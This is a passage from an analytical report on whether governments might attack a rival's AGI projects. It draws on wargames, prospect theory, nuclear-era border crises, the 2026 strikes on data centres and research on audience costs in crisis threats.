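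Players in an AGI exercise also have to accept the organisers' premise that AI has become, or may soon become, powerful enough to justify drastic measures. Real leaders would hear this claim from advisers who disagreed with one another, and many leaders might never accept it. This may be the largest difference between the games and a real decision, because the Two Moonshots players' advice depended so much on what they believed about AGI.

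A report carried by the Republic of Agora (2024) describes wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The invasion force faced defeat in 12 games, and in seven of those the Chinese team recommended using nuclear weapons. The report warns against inferring the probability of nuclear use from these numbers. The same caution applies to what losing blocs do in Intelligence Rising.

Some games could understate the danger instead. The RAND players all played the American side, so there was no Chinese team to misread their actions. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation, unrelated to AI, in which the American team believed it was showing restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A leader who would never attack after calmly assessing a rival's AI project might still do so after mistaking the rival's precautions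 for the start of a war.

### What Stokes recommends

The most prominent advice to prepare for an attack came from Stokes, whose CNAS report appeared on 27 August 2026. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers what each government should then do. Most of the report's nine recommendations concern ordinary competition and diplomacy, such as keeping American technology out of Chinese AI development and opening channels to Beijing that include AGI on the agenda. One is to rehearse a possible American intervention against a Chinese AGI project. A government could follow that recommendation and still conclude that it should never attack, because the advice is to study the decision.

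Another recommendation is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets AGI first. A government that expected this to work would have less reason to start a war, because coming second would do it less harm. Preparing to intervene has the opposite effect, because it makes an attack easier to order.

The report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, as quoted in the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted by the blogger ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, Stokes said at an online event on 3 September that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. If they have not yet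 done so, as his advice implies, a president who wanted to strike today would have no agreed standard of evidence.

Chinese commentators paid more attention to the strikes than to the caveats. An article the next day on the Chinese news site Guancha called the idea extremely reckless and objected that it used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. Many Chinese officials would probably see a real strike the same way, and might treat it as an unprovoked act of war whatever Washington said about the danger it was trying to prevent.

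### What American and Chinese leaders appear to believe

Belief in a first-mover advantage may make people more aggressive, but Mazarr thinks that for now leaders mostly do not hold it, at least in the form that would make them desperate. American officials and AI executives assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there. In most of the reports he has seen, Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual. They think that using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model, and that free, open models will win China influence abroad even if those models are somewhat weaker.

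In the CNAS report, Stokes is less certain about China, finding its motives mixed after weighing four interpretations of how far it is pursuing AGI. Public statements do not settle the matter. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping gave a speech presenting China as the leader of a new global AI order. CSIS read it as declaring China's intent to dominate the United States in the AI race, but a leader who hoped to win through widely used open models could have given the same speech.

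Some people in the Chinese military see AGI as a change in the nature of war. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the English version of an article by two scholars at China's National Defense University in the armed forces' newspaper, argues that AGI could decide a war. One of the scholars, Hu Xiaofeng, was a major general who designed the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system. The university trains China's most senior commanders, so its graduates may already know the argument. The article does not show that Xi accepts it.

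In the United States, the fear of coming second has so far led to more calls to race than to attack. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The American and Chinese leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions.

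This evidence suggests that neither government would attack the other's AI projects today, mainly because neither seems to think it is about to lose something irreplaceable. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do in a crisis. American confidence depends on being ahead and could disappear if a Chinese laboratory made a surprising breakthrough. A Chinese leader who now sees the race as gradual might change his mind after seeing an American company automate its research. Almost none of the evidence comes from the few people who would make the decision.

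### Gambling to avoid a loss

According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position. They dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, and they tend to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Political scientists have used the theory to explain why leaders in decline sometimes choose wars they will probably lose. That explanation would fit Mueller's example of Japan in 1941.

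Kahneman and Tversky gave the theory a standard mathematical form in 1992. A gain of x has the value:

v(x) = x^0.88

A loss of x has the value:

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 means each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes losses count more than twice as much as gains.

Suppose a leader believes that a rival's AGI will certainly cause the country a loss of 50 if nobody interferes. An attack has an even chance of preventing the loss completely, but if it fails, the resulting conflict raises the loss to 100. The expected loss is 50 either way. The certain loss scores −2.25 × 50^0.88, or −70.4. The attack scores half of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or −64.7, which is less bad, so the leader attacks.

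The preference for attacking comes entirely from the exponent. Both options involve only losses, so the 2.25 multiplier scales both scores equally and doesn't change which is better. The multiplier matters when a leader could gain as well as lose. An even chance of gaining 100 or losing 100 scores −36.0, so the same leader would refuse to start a war merely to get ahead. The preference for gambling is fairly weak. If the certain loss were 45 instead of 50, the leader would accept it rather than attack.

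A second part of prospect theory can reverse the result. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. Under the 1992 estimates for losses, people treat a 1 per cent chance as about 4 per cent and an even chance as about 45 per cent. The table adds a third option, an attack that is sure to stop the project but has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, counted as a loss of 5,000.

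| Option | Expected loss | Score with true probabilities | Score with weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a certain loss of 50 | 50 | −70.4 | −70.4 |
| Even chance of losing 100 | 50 | −64.7 | −58.8 |
| 1 per cent chance of losing 5,000 | 50 | −40.5 | −160.6 |

The nuclear gamble looks like the best of the three options if the leader uses the true probabilities, but by far the worst if the leader overweights the small chance of nuclear war. Prospect theory can therefore support both the view that a desperate leader would attack and the view that fear of nuclear war would prevent an attack. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely and how terrible the leader thinks that war would be.

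A leader told that a rival's AI project had a 1 per cent chance of ending in human extinction might overweight that danger too, treating it as 4 per cent. But Hertwig and colleagues found in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that people tend to underweight rare events when they learn the odds from their own experience rather than being told them. A leader who has lived through many crises without a nuclear war might come to think the next one is safe as well.

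### Whether the theory applies to politicians

Kahneman and Tversky estimated these numbers from choices that 25 graduate students made between sums of money. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, put the questions from the 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The general pattern held up well, with the original results recurring for 94 per cent of the questions, though the effects were often somewhat weaker. The study shows that the pattern is widespread, but because the questions were about hypothetical money, it doesn't show that the pattern extends to decisions about war.

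In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Overall, the politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgement as ordinary citizens, even though weighing risks is part of their job. How much risk they would take depended strongly on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or as losses.

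Two of those errors could affect a decision to attack. The politicians were more likely than citizens to stay with a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo, which in peacetime would favour leaving the rival alone. They were also more likely to keep investing in something that had already cost a lot. A government that had spent months on sabotage with little result might therefore find it harder to stop than to try something more violent. But none of these politicians was deciding whether to start a war, and a head of government would have far more advice and time than the experiment allowed.

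### Which outcome counts as a loss

Prospect theory does not specify which reference point a leader will adopt, and this is the most serious objection to using it here. The political scientist Jack Levy has made this objection to its use in international relations since the 1990s. An experimenter in a laboratory can set the reference point by describing the choice in a certain way, but government advisers with different aims will describe the same choice differently.

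Suppose the leader in the example has accepted that the rival will win the race and regards a loss of 100 as the new normal. Accepting the loss of 50 now looks like a certain gain of 50, which scores 31.3. Attacking looks like an even chance of gaining 100, which scores 28.8. The leader therefore holds back, although the outcomes and probabilities are the same as before.

The theory also doesn't specify which option is the gamble. The example assumed that waiting meant a certain loss, but a rival's AGI project may fail or turn out to be harmless, while an attack is sure to bring some retaliation and a break in trade. If attacking means a certain loss of 50 and waiting carries an even chance of losing 100, the scores are again −70.4 and −64.7, but now attacking has the worse score. A leader who hates to accept a certain loss would then take a chance on the rival's project. This version may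 be more realistic, because forecasts about AGI are very uncertain, while the immediate losses from an attack are easy to foresee.

American leaders who are used to being ahead would probably regard being overtaken as a loss. Chinese leaders might also regard falling further behind as a loss, or they might compare their position with how far behind they were a decade ago and still see a gain. A historian could choose whichever reference point explained the decision afterwards, but a government trying to predict whether its rival would attack has to guess the reference point beforehand, when the rival's own advisers may still be arguing about it.

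## Whether an attack on a nuclear-armed state would stay limited

A threat to strike a rival's data centres is easier to believe if the fighting seems likely to stay limited. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival to hold back its AI development. But nuclear-armed states have fought each other several times since 1969, and in 2026 Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres during wars.

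### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out that nuclear deterrence might make smaller wars more likely. When two states can destroy each other, each knows the other wants to avoid a nuclear war. A government may then feel safe starting a limited fight, because it expects its opponent to accept a small loss rather than risk a nuclear war. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

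A leader could apply the same reasoning to AI and conclude that no government would launch nuclear missiles over a few ruined buildings. That belief lowers the leader's estimate of w, the chance that an attack starts a war, and makes the threat more credible. But the victim could also conclude that fear of nuclear war makes it safe to bomb a data centre in return.

Much of the danger therefore lies in the exchange that follows. Let n be the chance that any single blow leads to nuclear war, and p the chance that the other side hits back if it does not. Adding up the risk from the first blow, the reply, the reply to that and so on gives a total chance of nuclear war of:

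n / (1 − p × (1 − n))

With n at 2 per cent and p at one half, the total is about 4 per cent. If p is 0.9, the total rises to 17 per cent, although each blow is no more dangerous than before. In the earlier case where the rival's success and a war would each mean a loss of 1,000, a leader would attack if q was above 0.08 when p is one half, but only if it was above 0.34 when p is 0.9. These figures leave out the damage from the non-nuclear fighting. They also assume later blows are no riskier than the first, which is probably too optimistic.

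Statistics give the paradox little support. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found in 2015 that pairs of nuclear-armed states were neither significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs nor significantly more prone to low-level conflict, though there have been so few such pairs that a real effect would be hard to detect. Paul Kapur, who studies South Asia, objects to the paradox for a different reason. He argues that Pakistan was willing to start small fights because the danger of escalation restrained India's larger army and brought in foreign mediators. If he is right, a state that wants the benefits of a limited attack has to accept a real risk that it will not stay limited.

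### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. Soviet forces counterattacked on 15 March with tanks, artillery and rockets. By Moscow's count, the two clashes killed 58 Soviet troops, and estimates of Chinese deaths range from a few dozen to several hundred. In August Soviet troops killed about 30 Chinese soldiers in a fight on the Xinjiang border.

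The Soviet Union then began hinting at something much bigger, an attack on China's nuclear sites. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack. Nine days later the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out other governments too. In September a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB wrote in a London newspaper about a possible strike. China had nuclear weapons by then but no missile that could reach Moscow.

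Chinese leaders had dismissed earlier warnings. Michael Gerson, who studied the crisis for the American research organisation CNA, thinks they became alarmed when they learned Moscow was consulting foreign governments. On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and they agreed to reopen border talks. Zhou also told Kosygin that China would treat a strike on its nuclear sites as war and fight to the end. Hu Xijin gave much the same advice about data centres in 2026.

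The agreement did not calm Beijing for long. In October, just before the talks, senior Chinese leaders left the capital because they feared the Soviet delegation's arrival was cover for a surprise attack. China's armed forces went on alert. That same month, President Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, mainly because of Vietnam. No outside government mediated, although Washington let Moscow know that a wider war would concern it. The border fighting died down, but the two countries did not settle most of the dispute until 1991.

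Moscow's threat against China is the closest precedent for a threat to attack a nuclear-armed rival's strategic programme, and it probably helped to change China's behaviour. But Moscow was asking for talks about a border, which was a small concession for China. China gave up no territory at the time and went on building nuclear weapons. Halting AI research would be a much larger concession.

It is also unclear whether Moscow would have attacked. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister favoured a massive nuclear attack, but others feared an endless war with a country of some 800 million people. If Shevchenko was right, China's huge population and army restrained Moscow more than China's few nuclear weapons did.

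### Kargil, 1999

In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side. Pakistan claimed they were local militants. India discovered them in May and took until late July to drive them out.

India used artillery and aircraft, but Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee forbade his forces to cross the line. They therefore had to attack uphill, when they might otherwise have cut the Pakistani supply routes from behind. India lost 527 soldiers. Estimates of Pakistani deaths range from about 400 to more than 1,000.

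At the end of May, Pakistan's foreign secretary said that his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. Bruce Riedel, then on President Clinton's staff, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing nuclear missiles. When Clinton raised this with Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in Washington on 4 July, Sharif seemed not to know about it. He agreed to pull the troops back. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied the story and wrote that the country's nuclear weapons were not yet operational.

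The Pakistani planners seem to have expected their nuclear weapons to keep India from widening the war. India did hold back, though international opinion also gave it a reason to. Pakistan still lost the posts. If Riedel's account is right, Pakistan's prime minister was negotiating an end to the fighting without knowing what his own army was doing with its missiles, which weakens the idea that leaders control how far a limited fight goes.

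### India and Pakistan, 2019 and 2025

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called one of the group's training camps near Balakot. India had not bombed undisputed Pakistani territory since the 1971 war. India called the raid a "non-military" action and said it had killed many militants, but satellite images showed little sign of damage.

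Pakistan replied the next day with bombs that it said it had aimed at open ground near Indian military posts. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, while Indian air defences hit one of their own helicopters and killed seven people. Pakistan publicly called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. India reportedly threatened to fire missiles, and Pakistan promised to fire more in return. American, Saudi and Emirati officials urged restraint, and the crisis eased when Pakistan sent the pilot home on 1 March.

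The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 went further. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, and on 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militants, some of them in Pakistan's heartland province of Punjab. Both countries lost aircraft or claimed to have shot them down, and each attacked the other with drones. By 10 May they were attacking each other's air bases. Pakistan reported more than 50 deaths in the four days, and India more than 20.

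The bases India hit included Nur Khan, in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the nuclear command body, but the defence minister then denied that one was planned. President Trump announced a ceasefire the same day, and both governments claimed victory. Pakistan thanked Trump, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged the ceasefire directly.

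India went further in each of these crises than in the one before. It stayed behind the Line of Control in 1999, bombed a wooded hill in 2019 and hit bases near Pakistan's military headquarters in 2025. A leader could conclude that strikes on a nuclear-armed state are safer than people once thought. The pattern may equally mean that each government is learning to accept more risk without knowing how much more it can safely take. After a car bomb killed more than a dozen people in Delhi in November 2025, India did not respond with strikes like those it had launched in May.

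### Why a short record is weak evidence

All four of these crises ended without nuclear use, but that is weak evidence of how dangerous they were. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of nuclear war, there would still have been a 41 per cent chance of getting through all four. At one in a hundred each, the chance would have been 96 per cent. It is therefore hard to tell from the outcomes whether the risk was high or low, which matters greatly to a leader deciding whether to bomb a data centre.

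Testimony does not settle the matter either, because people who helped to end a crisis have a reason to remember it as severe, while a government that took the risk would rather call it controlled. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state in 2019, wrote in his memoirs that India and Pakistan came close to a nuclear exchange that February, but others have doubted it. Some dangers also depend on timing. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and hurt nobody. Pakistan might have interpreted the same accident very differently during the air battles of 2019 or 2025.

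### The attacks on data centres in 2026

The clashes between nuclear powers had nothing to do with AI. In early March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Amazon said drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

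One of Iran's news agencies said that the attack in Bahrain was meant to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn noted that the American armed forces run some of their work on Amazon's systems, including an AI model that they use for intelligence. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that Iran hit the Bahrain site again on 21 July, and that the United States attacked a data centre in Iran.

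Iran may also have wanted to create hesitation about the Emirates' plans for AI infrastructure, as Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. But frightening investors away from a neighbour is very different from stopping a rival's AGI project, and the sites that Iran hit were ordinary cloud facilities rather than AI data centres.

Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres in the autumn. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes strikes on two in Kyiv on 25 and 26 September. One kept its services going from backup sites, but the other had to shut down, which took several television channels off the air. Russia's defence ministry said the centres handled intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thought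 Russia was trying to weaken Ukraine's economy because Russian forces were doing badly at the front, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

Ukraine answered between 8 and 11 October with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and much of its AI development. It then struck sites serving Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, and the social network VKontakte, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Kyiv called the attacks retaliation, according to Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026). On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed another Ukrainian data centre.

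All of these attacks took place in wars already under way, and none was meant to stop a rival from reaching AGI. Ukraine may have welcomed the damage to Russian AI, but Russia was not a contender in the race to AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites an estimate that Russia was up to five years behind the United States and China, and predicts that the strikes will have little effect on the global race. The attacks are therefore good evidence that governments at war see data centres as fair targets, but they give little reason to think that a government at peace would start a war by bombing one.

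The Yandex strikes give some evidence of what an attack on AI data centres can achieve. The first site hit houses two of the company's three AI supercomputers, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). According to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), fire and smoke probably caused serious damage to all three machines, and cleaning would take months and replacing damaged chips perhaps years. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but not for losing three in four days.

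This supports the view that frontier AI is easy to disrupt, and it would raise r in the earlier calculation. But much of the delay comes from Russia's difficulty in buying American chips. The United States could replace its losses more easily than Russia can, and probably more easily than China, which also faces American export controls. So an American attack on China might cause a longer delay than a Chinese attack on the United States that destroyed the same number of machines.

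Ukraine also attacked deep inside a nuclear-armed state without provoking a nuclear response. This supports the view that a strike on AI sites could stay limited, but it is a weaker precedent than it looks. Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than four years and could respond by doing more of the same. Ukraine's long list of targets already included oil refineries and warehouses when it hit the data centres, whereas a peacetime strike on Chinese or American soil would be the first such attack. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that the drones might be the start of a nuclear attack.

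### Iran's threat against AI data centres

On 30 November, Mohsen Rezaei warned of what would happen if President Trump restarted the war. His warning covered AI data centres that American companies were still building in the Middle East. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran’s top security official threatens ‘economic crisis’ if US restarts war* quotes him predicting a "massive collapse" of the American capital market that would hit every family's investments.

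Rezaei's threat reverses the logic of MAIM, because Iran is threatening AI so that a rival will hold back its air force. The data centres are valuable as hostages because Americans have invested money in them, so the threat would be just as strong even if they could never produce AGI.

The threat is nevertheless believable. Iran has hit data centres in the Gulf before, and it would already be at war if the condition were met, so carrying out the threat would add little to the danger it faced. It is less clear what counts as restarting the war. The fighting had never fully stopped, so both governments had to guess how much violence the other would tolerate.

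### Strikes deep inside the United States or China

The border clashes stayed limited partly because they were fought over an island in a river and a row of mountain posts, which governments value but can lose without endangering the state. Even in 2025, when India struck Pakistan's heartland, it first hit militants' buildings and announced that it had avoided the armed forces. China and India had agreed not to use guns in the Galwan valley, so when their troops fought there in June 2020, they used clubs, stones and their hands, killing at least 24 people. The United States and China have no such understanding about data centres, and most of their large AI sites are well inside their borders, where neither has bombed the other.

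Distance also affects how an attack looks to the victim. To bomb sites far inland, American forces might first have to blind Chinese radars or disable air defences and command posts, some of which may also protect China's nuclear forces. Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2017 that a conventional American campaign that wore down China's nuclear forces could persuade its leaders to use nuclear weapons while they still had them. India's 2025 strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase raised a similar worry, even though India was only trying to hit an airfield. Delaney points out that Americans could likewise mistake a limited Chinese missile strike for a nuclear one.

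India and Pakistan could also stop because each had done enough. Indian leaders wanted to punish an attack and be seen doing it, so they could declare success even if the bombs had hit little. Pakistan could point to the aircraft it had shot down. Doubt about the damage helped both governments, since neither public had to accept that its side had lost. A government attacking an AGI project needs to actually stop it. If the strike misses the crucial machines, or the engineers restart from a saved copy elsewhere, the government still has the same reason to attack, so p stays high on the attacker's side.

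The victim would also find it harder to stop fighting. In 2025 Pakistan lost some buildings and had runways damaged, but it could repair them. A government that believed it was months from superintelligence would have lost what it saw as its only chance, and the rival that attacked it might be months from superintelligence too. The government would have a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres in return, even if it otherwise wanted the war to end.

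Outsiders, chiefly the United States, helped to end the three clashes between India and Pakistan. The United States had influence with both countries and could offer each a way to back down without appearing to yield to the other. No country has that kind of influence with both Washington and Beijing. The 1969 clash between the Soviet Union and China had no mediator either. Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to telephone Beijing that March, but a Chinese operator refused to put him through, and he did not meet the Chinese premier until almost six months later. An AI crisis that lasted only weeks would not allow for so long a delay.

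Low casualties might still help keep an attack limited. Data centres employ few people for their size, and Yandex reported no injuries at Vladimir, the last of its three sites to be hit, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). Attackers could choose an isolated site and strike at night. If nobody died, the rival's leaders would have more room to respond mildly. But an attack designed to kill nobody would probably leave most of the rival's computing power intact, so its government would be deciding how to respond while still able to finish the project.

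## Whether a public threat binds the leader who makes it

A president who doubted that bombing a rival's data centres was wise might still order it after threatening to do so on television. Backing down would lose the president political support at home, which is known as an audience cost. If the rival knows this, it has more reason to believe the threat. This argument holds only if voters do punish empty threats and the rival expects them to.

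### Fearon's argument

The political scientist James Fearon set out the theory in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He models a crisis as a public contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The longer the confrontation lasts, the more backing down hurts a leader politically. Leaders who do not intend to fight therefore have a reason to back down early or never make the threat, so a rival can infer that a leader who keeps going is probably willing to fight.

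In a model by Michael Tomz of Stanford University, from *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009), a leader whose threat is ignored attacks only if war would be less bad than the reaction at home to backing down. The table applies this to three imaginary leaders who have threatened to bomb an AI project. The scores are invented, and zero is the score for making no threat and letting the project go ahead.

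| Leader | Attack | Back down, no audience cost | Back down, audience cost of 30 | Choice with the audience cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 5 | 0 | −30 | Attack |
| Reluctant | −20 | 0 | −30 | Attack |
| Unwilling | −60 | 0 | −30 | Back down |

The audience cost changes only the reluctant leader's decision, turning a 20-point advantage for backing down into a 10-point advantage for attacking.

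Suppose the rival sees a 20 per cent chance that it faces the willing leader, 30 per cent the reluctant one and 50 per cent the unwilling one. If leaders faced no penalty for empty threats, all three would make them, and the rival would still put the chance of attack at 20 per cent. With an audience cost of 30, the reluctant leader would attack too, which raises the chance to 50 per cent. The cost also discourages the unwilling leader from bluffing. If that leader made the threat only one time in five, the rival's estimate on hearing it would rise to 83 per cent. That is just enough to stop the rival with little to lose in the earlier example, which would give way only above 80 per cent.

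Some leaders who are unwilling to carry out a threat may still bluff. If such a leader values stopping the project at 50, a bluff is worth trying whenever the rival is more than 37.5 per cent likely to give way.

Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, usually a democracy, is less likely to back down. By this reasoning, an American threat against Chinese AI would be more believable than a Chinese threat against American AI. But public commitments might also lead to a war that neither side wanted. If the American president threatened to attack and China's leader publicly promised to finish the project, both might be committed before either learned how determined the other was.

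### Paying a cost in advance

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat believable. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they back down, or they can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilisation.

Suppose the reluctant leader spends 30 on military preparations instead of making a public threat. The money is spent whether or not the leader attacks, so attacking now scores −50 and backing down −30, and the leader still backs down. The spending may reveal resolve, because an unwilling leader might not think it worth the expense, but it doesn't make the leader more willing to attack.

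In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), Slantchev points out that mobilisation costs money and also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. Moving missile submarines within range of Chinese data centres would likewise cost money and make an attack more likely to succeed. But Slantchev's model allows for bluffing, so China could not be sure that the submarines meant an attack was coming.

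Small costs may do little to make a threat believable. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) reports experiments on how people judge threats backed by different kinds of cost. A low sunk cost, or a low penalty for backing down, made a threat no more believable than one that cost nothing to make, while a high one made it much more believable. The exception was a cost that the threatening side could recover by carrying out the threat, which helped even when it was low. Spending on shelters might be an example, since a government gets some of its value back if it goes to war.

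### What voters say about empty threats

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that the public punishes empty threats. Tomz surveyed 1,127 American adults online about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Half read that the president stayed out of the conflict, and the others read that the president threatened to use force but did not follow through. In both versions the invader took over its neighbour, so the outcome could not explain any difference in opinion between the groups. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49 per cent disapproved of the president's conduct, compared with 33 per cent of those who read that the president stayed out.

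The 16-percentage-point difference is the audience cost. A president might well want to avoid it, but about half of those who read about the empty threat did not disapprove.

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, note that Tomz found no sign that displays of force before a conflict increased the penalty for backing down. The penalty grew only if the president backed down after fighting had begun. If so, a leader cannot become steadily more committed during a crisis in the way Fearon's model requires. But Trager and Vavreck found that the penalty can be large enough for a president to prefer fighting a war that the country will not win.

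For audience costs to affect a crisis, leaders also have to expect them. Tomz and three students tested this in 2006 by putting a similar scenario to 47 members of the British Parliament. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59 per cent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. The sample was small, but the wide gap suggests that many politicians expect a penalty.

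Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that when a leader backs down from a threat, some people disapprove because they objected to the threat itself. A voter who never wanted to risk war may disapprove of a president who makes a threat and backs down, but would have disapproved even more if the president had fought. Tomz's comparison counts this voter's disapproval as part of the audience cost, although it gives the president no reason to attack. Kertzer and Brutger designed an experiment to separate this belligerence cost from punishment for inconsistency. They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about consistency, and that the balance between the two varies considerably with a leader's supporters. A threat to bomb a data centre may therefore bind a president with hawkish voters more than one whose supporters fear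 war.

Surveys that describe a president saying one thing and doing another may measure a general dislike of inconsistent politicians more than any concern about the country's credibility. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people dislike such politicians on any subject.

### How new information excuses a retreat

A president can greatly reduce the penalty by giving a good reason for backing down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz told some respondents that the president had dropped a threat after receiving new information. Approval was 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a president who had never become involved. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a penalty.

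In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues repeated the test in 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited online. They also asked about presidents who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. The table gives the share of respondents who approved of each president.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% |
| Threatened force and backed down | 29% |
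| Threatened force and backed down, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out but used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out but used force, citing new information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for backing down without an explanation, more than in Tomz's survey. A president who gave an explanation scored 14 points higher than one who had never made the threat. The explanation was unusually strong, because respondents read that new information showed intervention was against American interests and that military experts agreed. In a follow-up survey, either intelligence or expert agreement alone also reduced the penalty.

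Respondents had no reason to doubt this information. In reality, opposition politicians would dispute it, and officials might leak a different assessment. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how easily a president can escape punishment for backing down. But a president may not need secret intelligence to reduce that punishment. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) found that their respondents punished both Donald Trump and Barack Obama for backing down, but less so if the president said that backing down served American interests.

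A deterrent threat has to come with a promise to leave the rival alone if it stops, and the same research bears on that promise. In Levy and colleagues' survey, the president lost 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out of a war. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports another team's 2021 repeat of the experiment, which confirmed the penalty for abandoning a threat but found none for breaking a promise to stay out. Public opinion may therefore put less pressure on a president to keep a promise not to attack than to carry out a threat.

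### The historical objections

Surveys show how people react to a short story about a crisis, but historians have had trouble finding audience costs in real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 and found no clear case in which a public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway and then punished the leader for not following through. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which they consider the clearest ultimatum, the public did not punish the leader who backed down. When audience costs did matter, the public had usually wanted a tough policy before the leader said anything, which makes it hard to tell whether voters were angry about the broken threat or the weak policy.

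Leaders also rarely make threats that would bind them. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises that found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences" because they wanted to learn more about the opponent before deciding whether to fight. Clear ultimatums almost always came from leaders who had already decided to fight.

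In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg similarly found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of the dozen great-power crises he studied.

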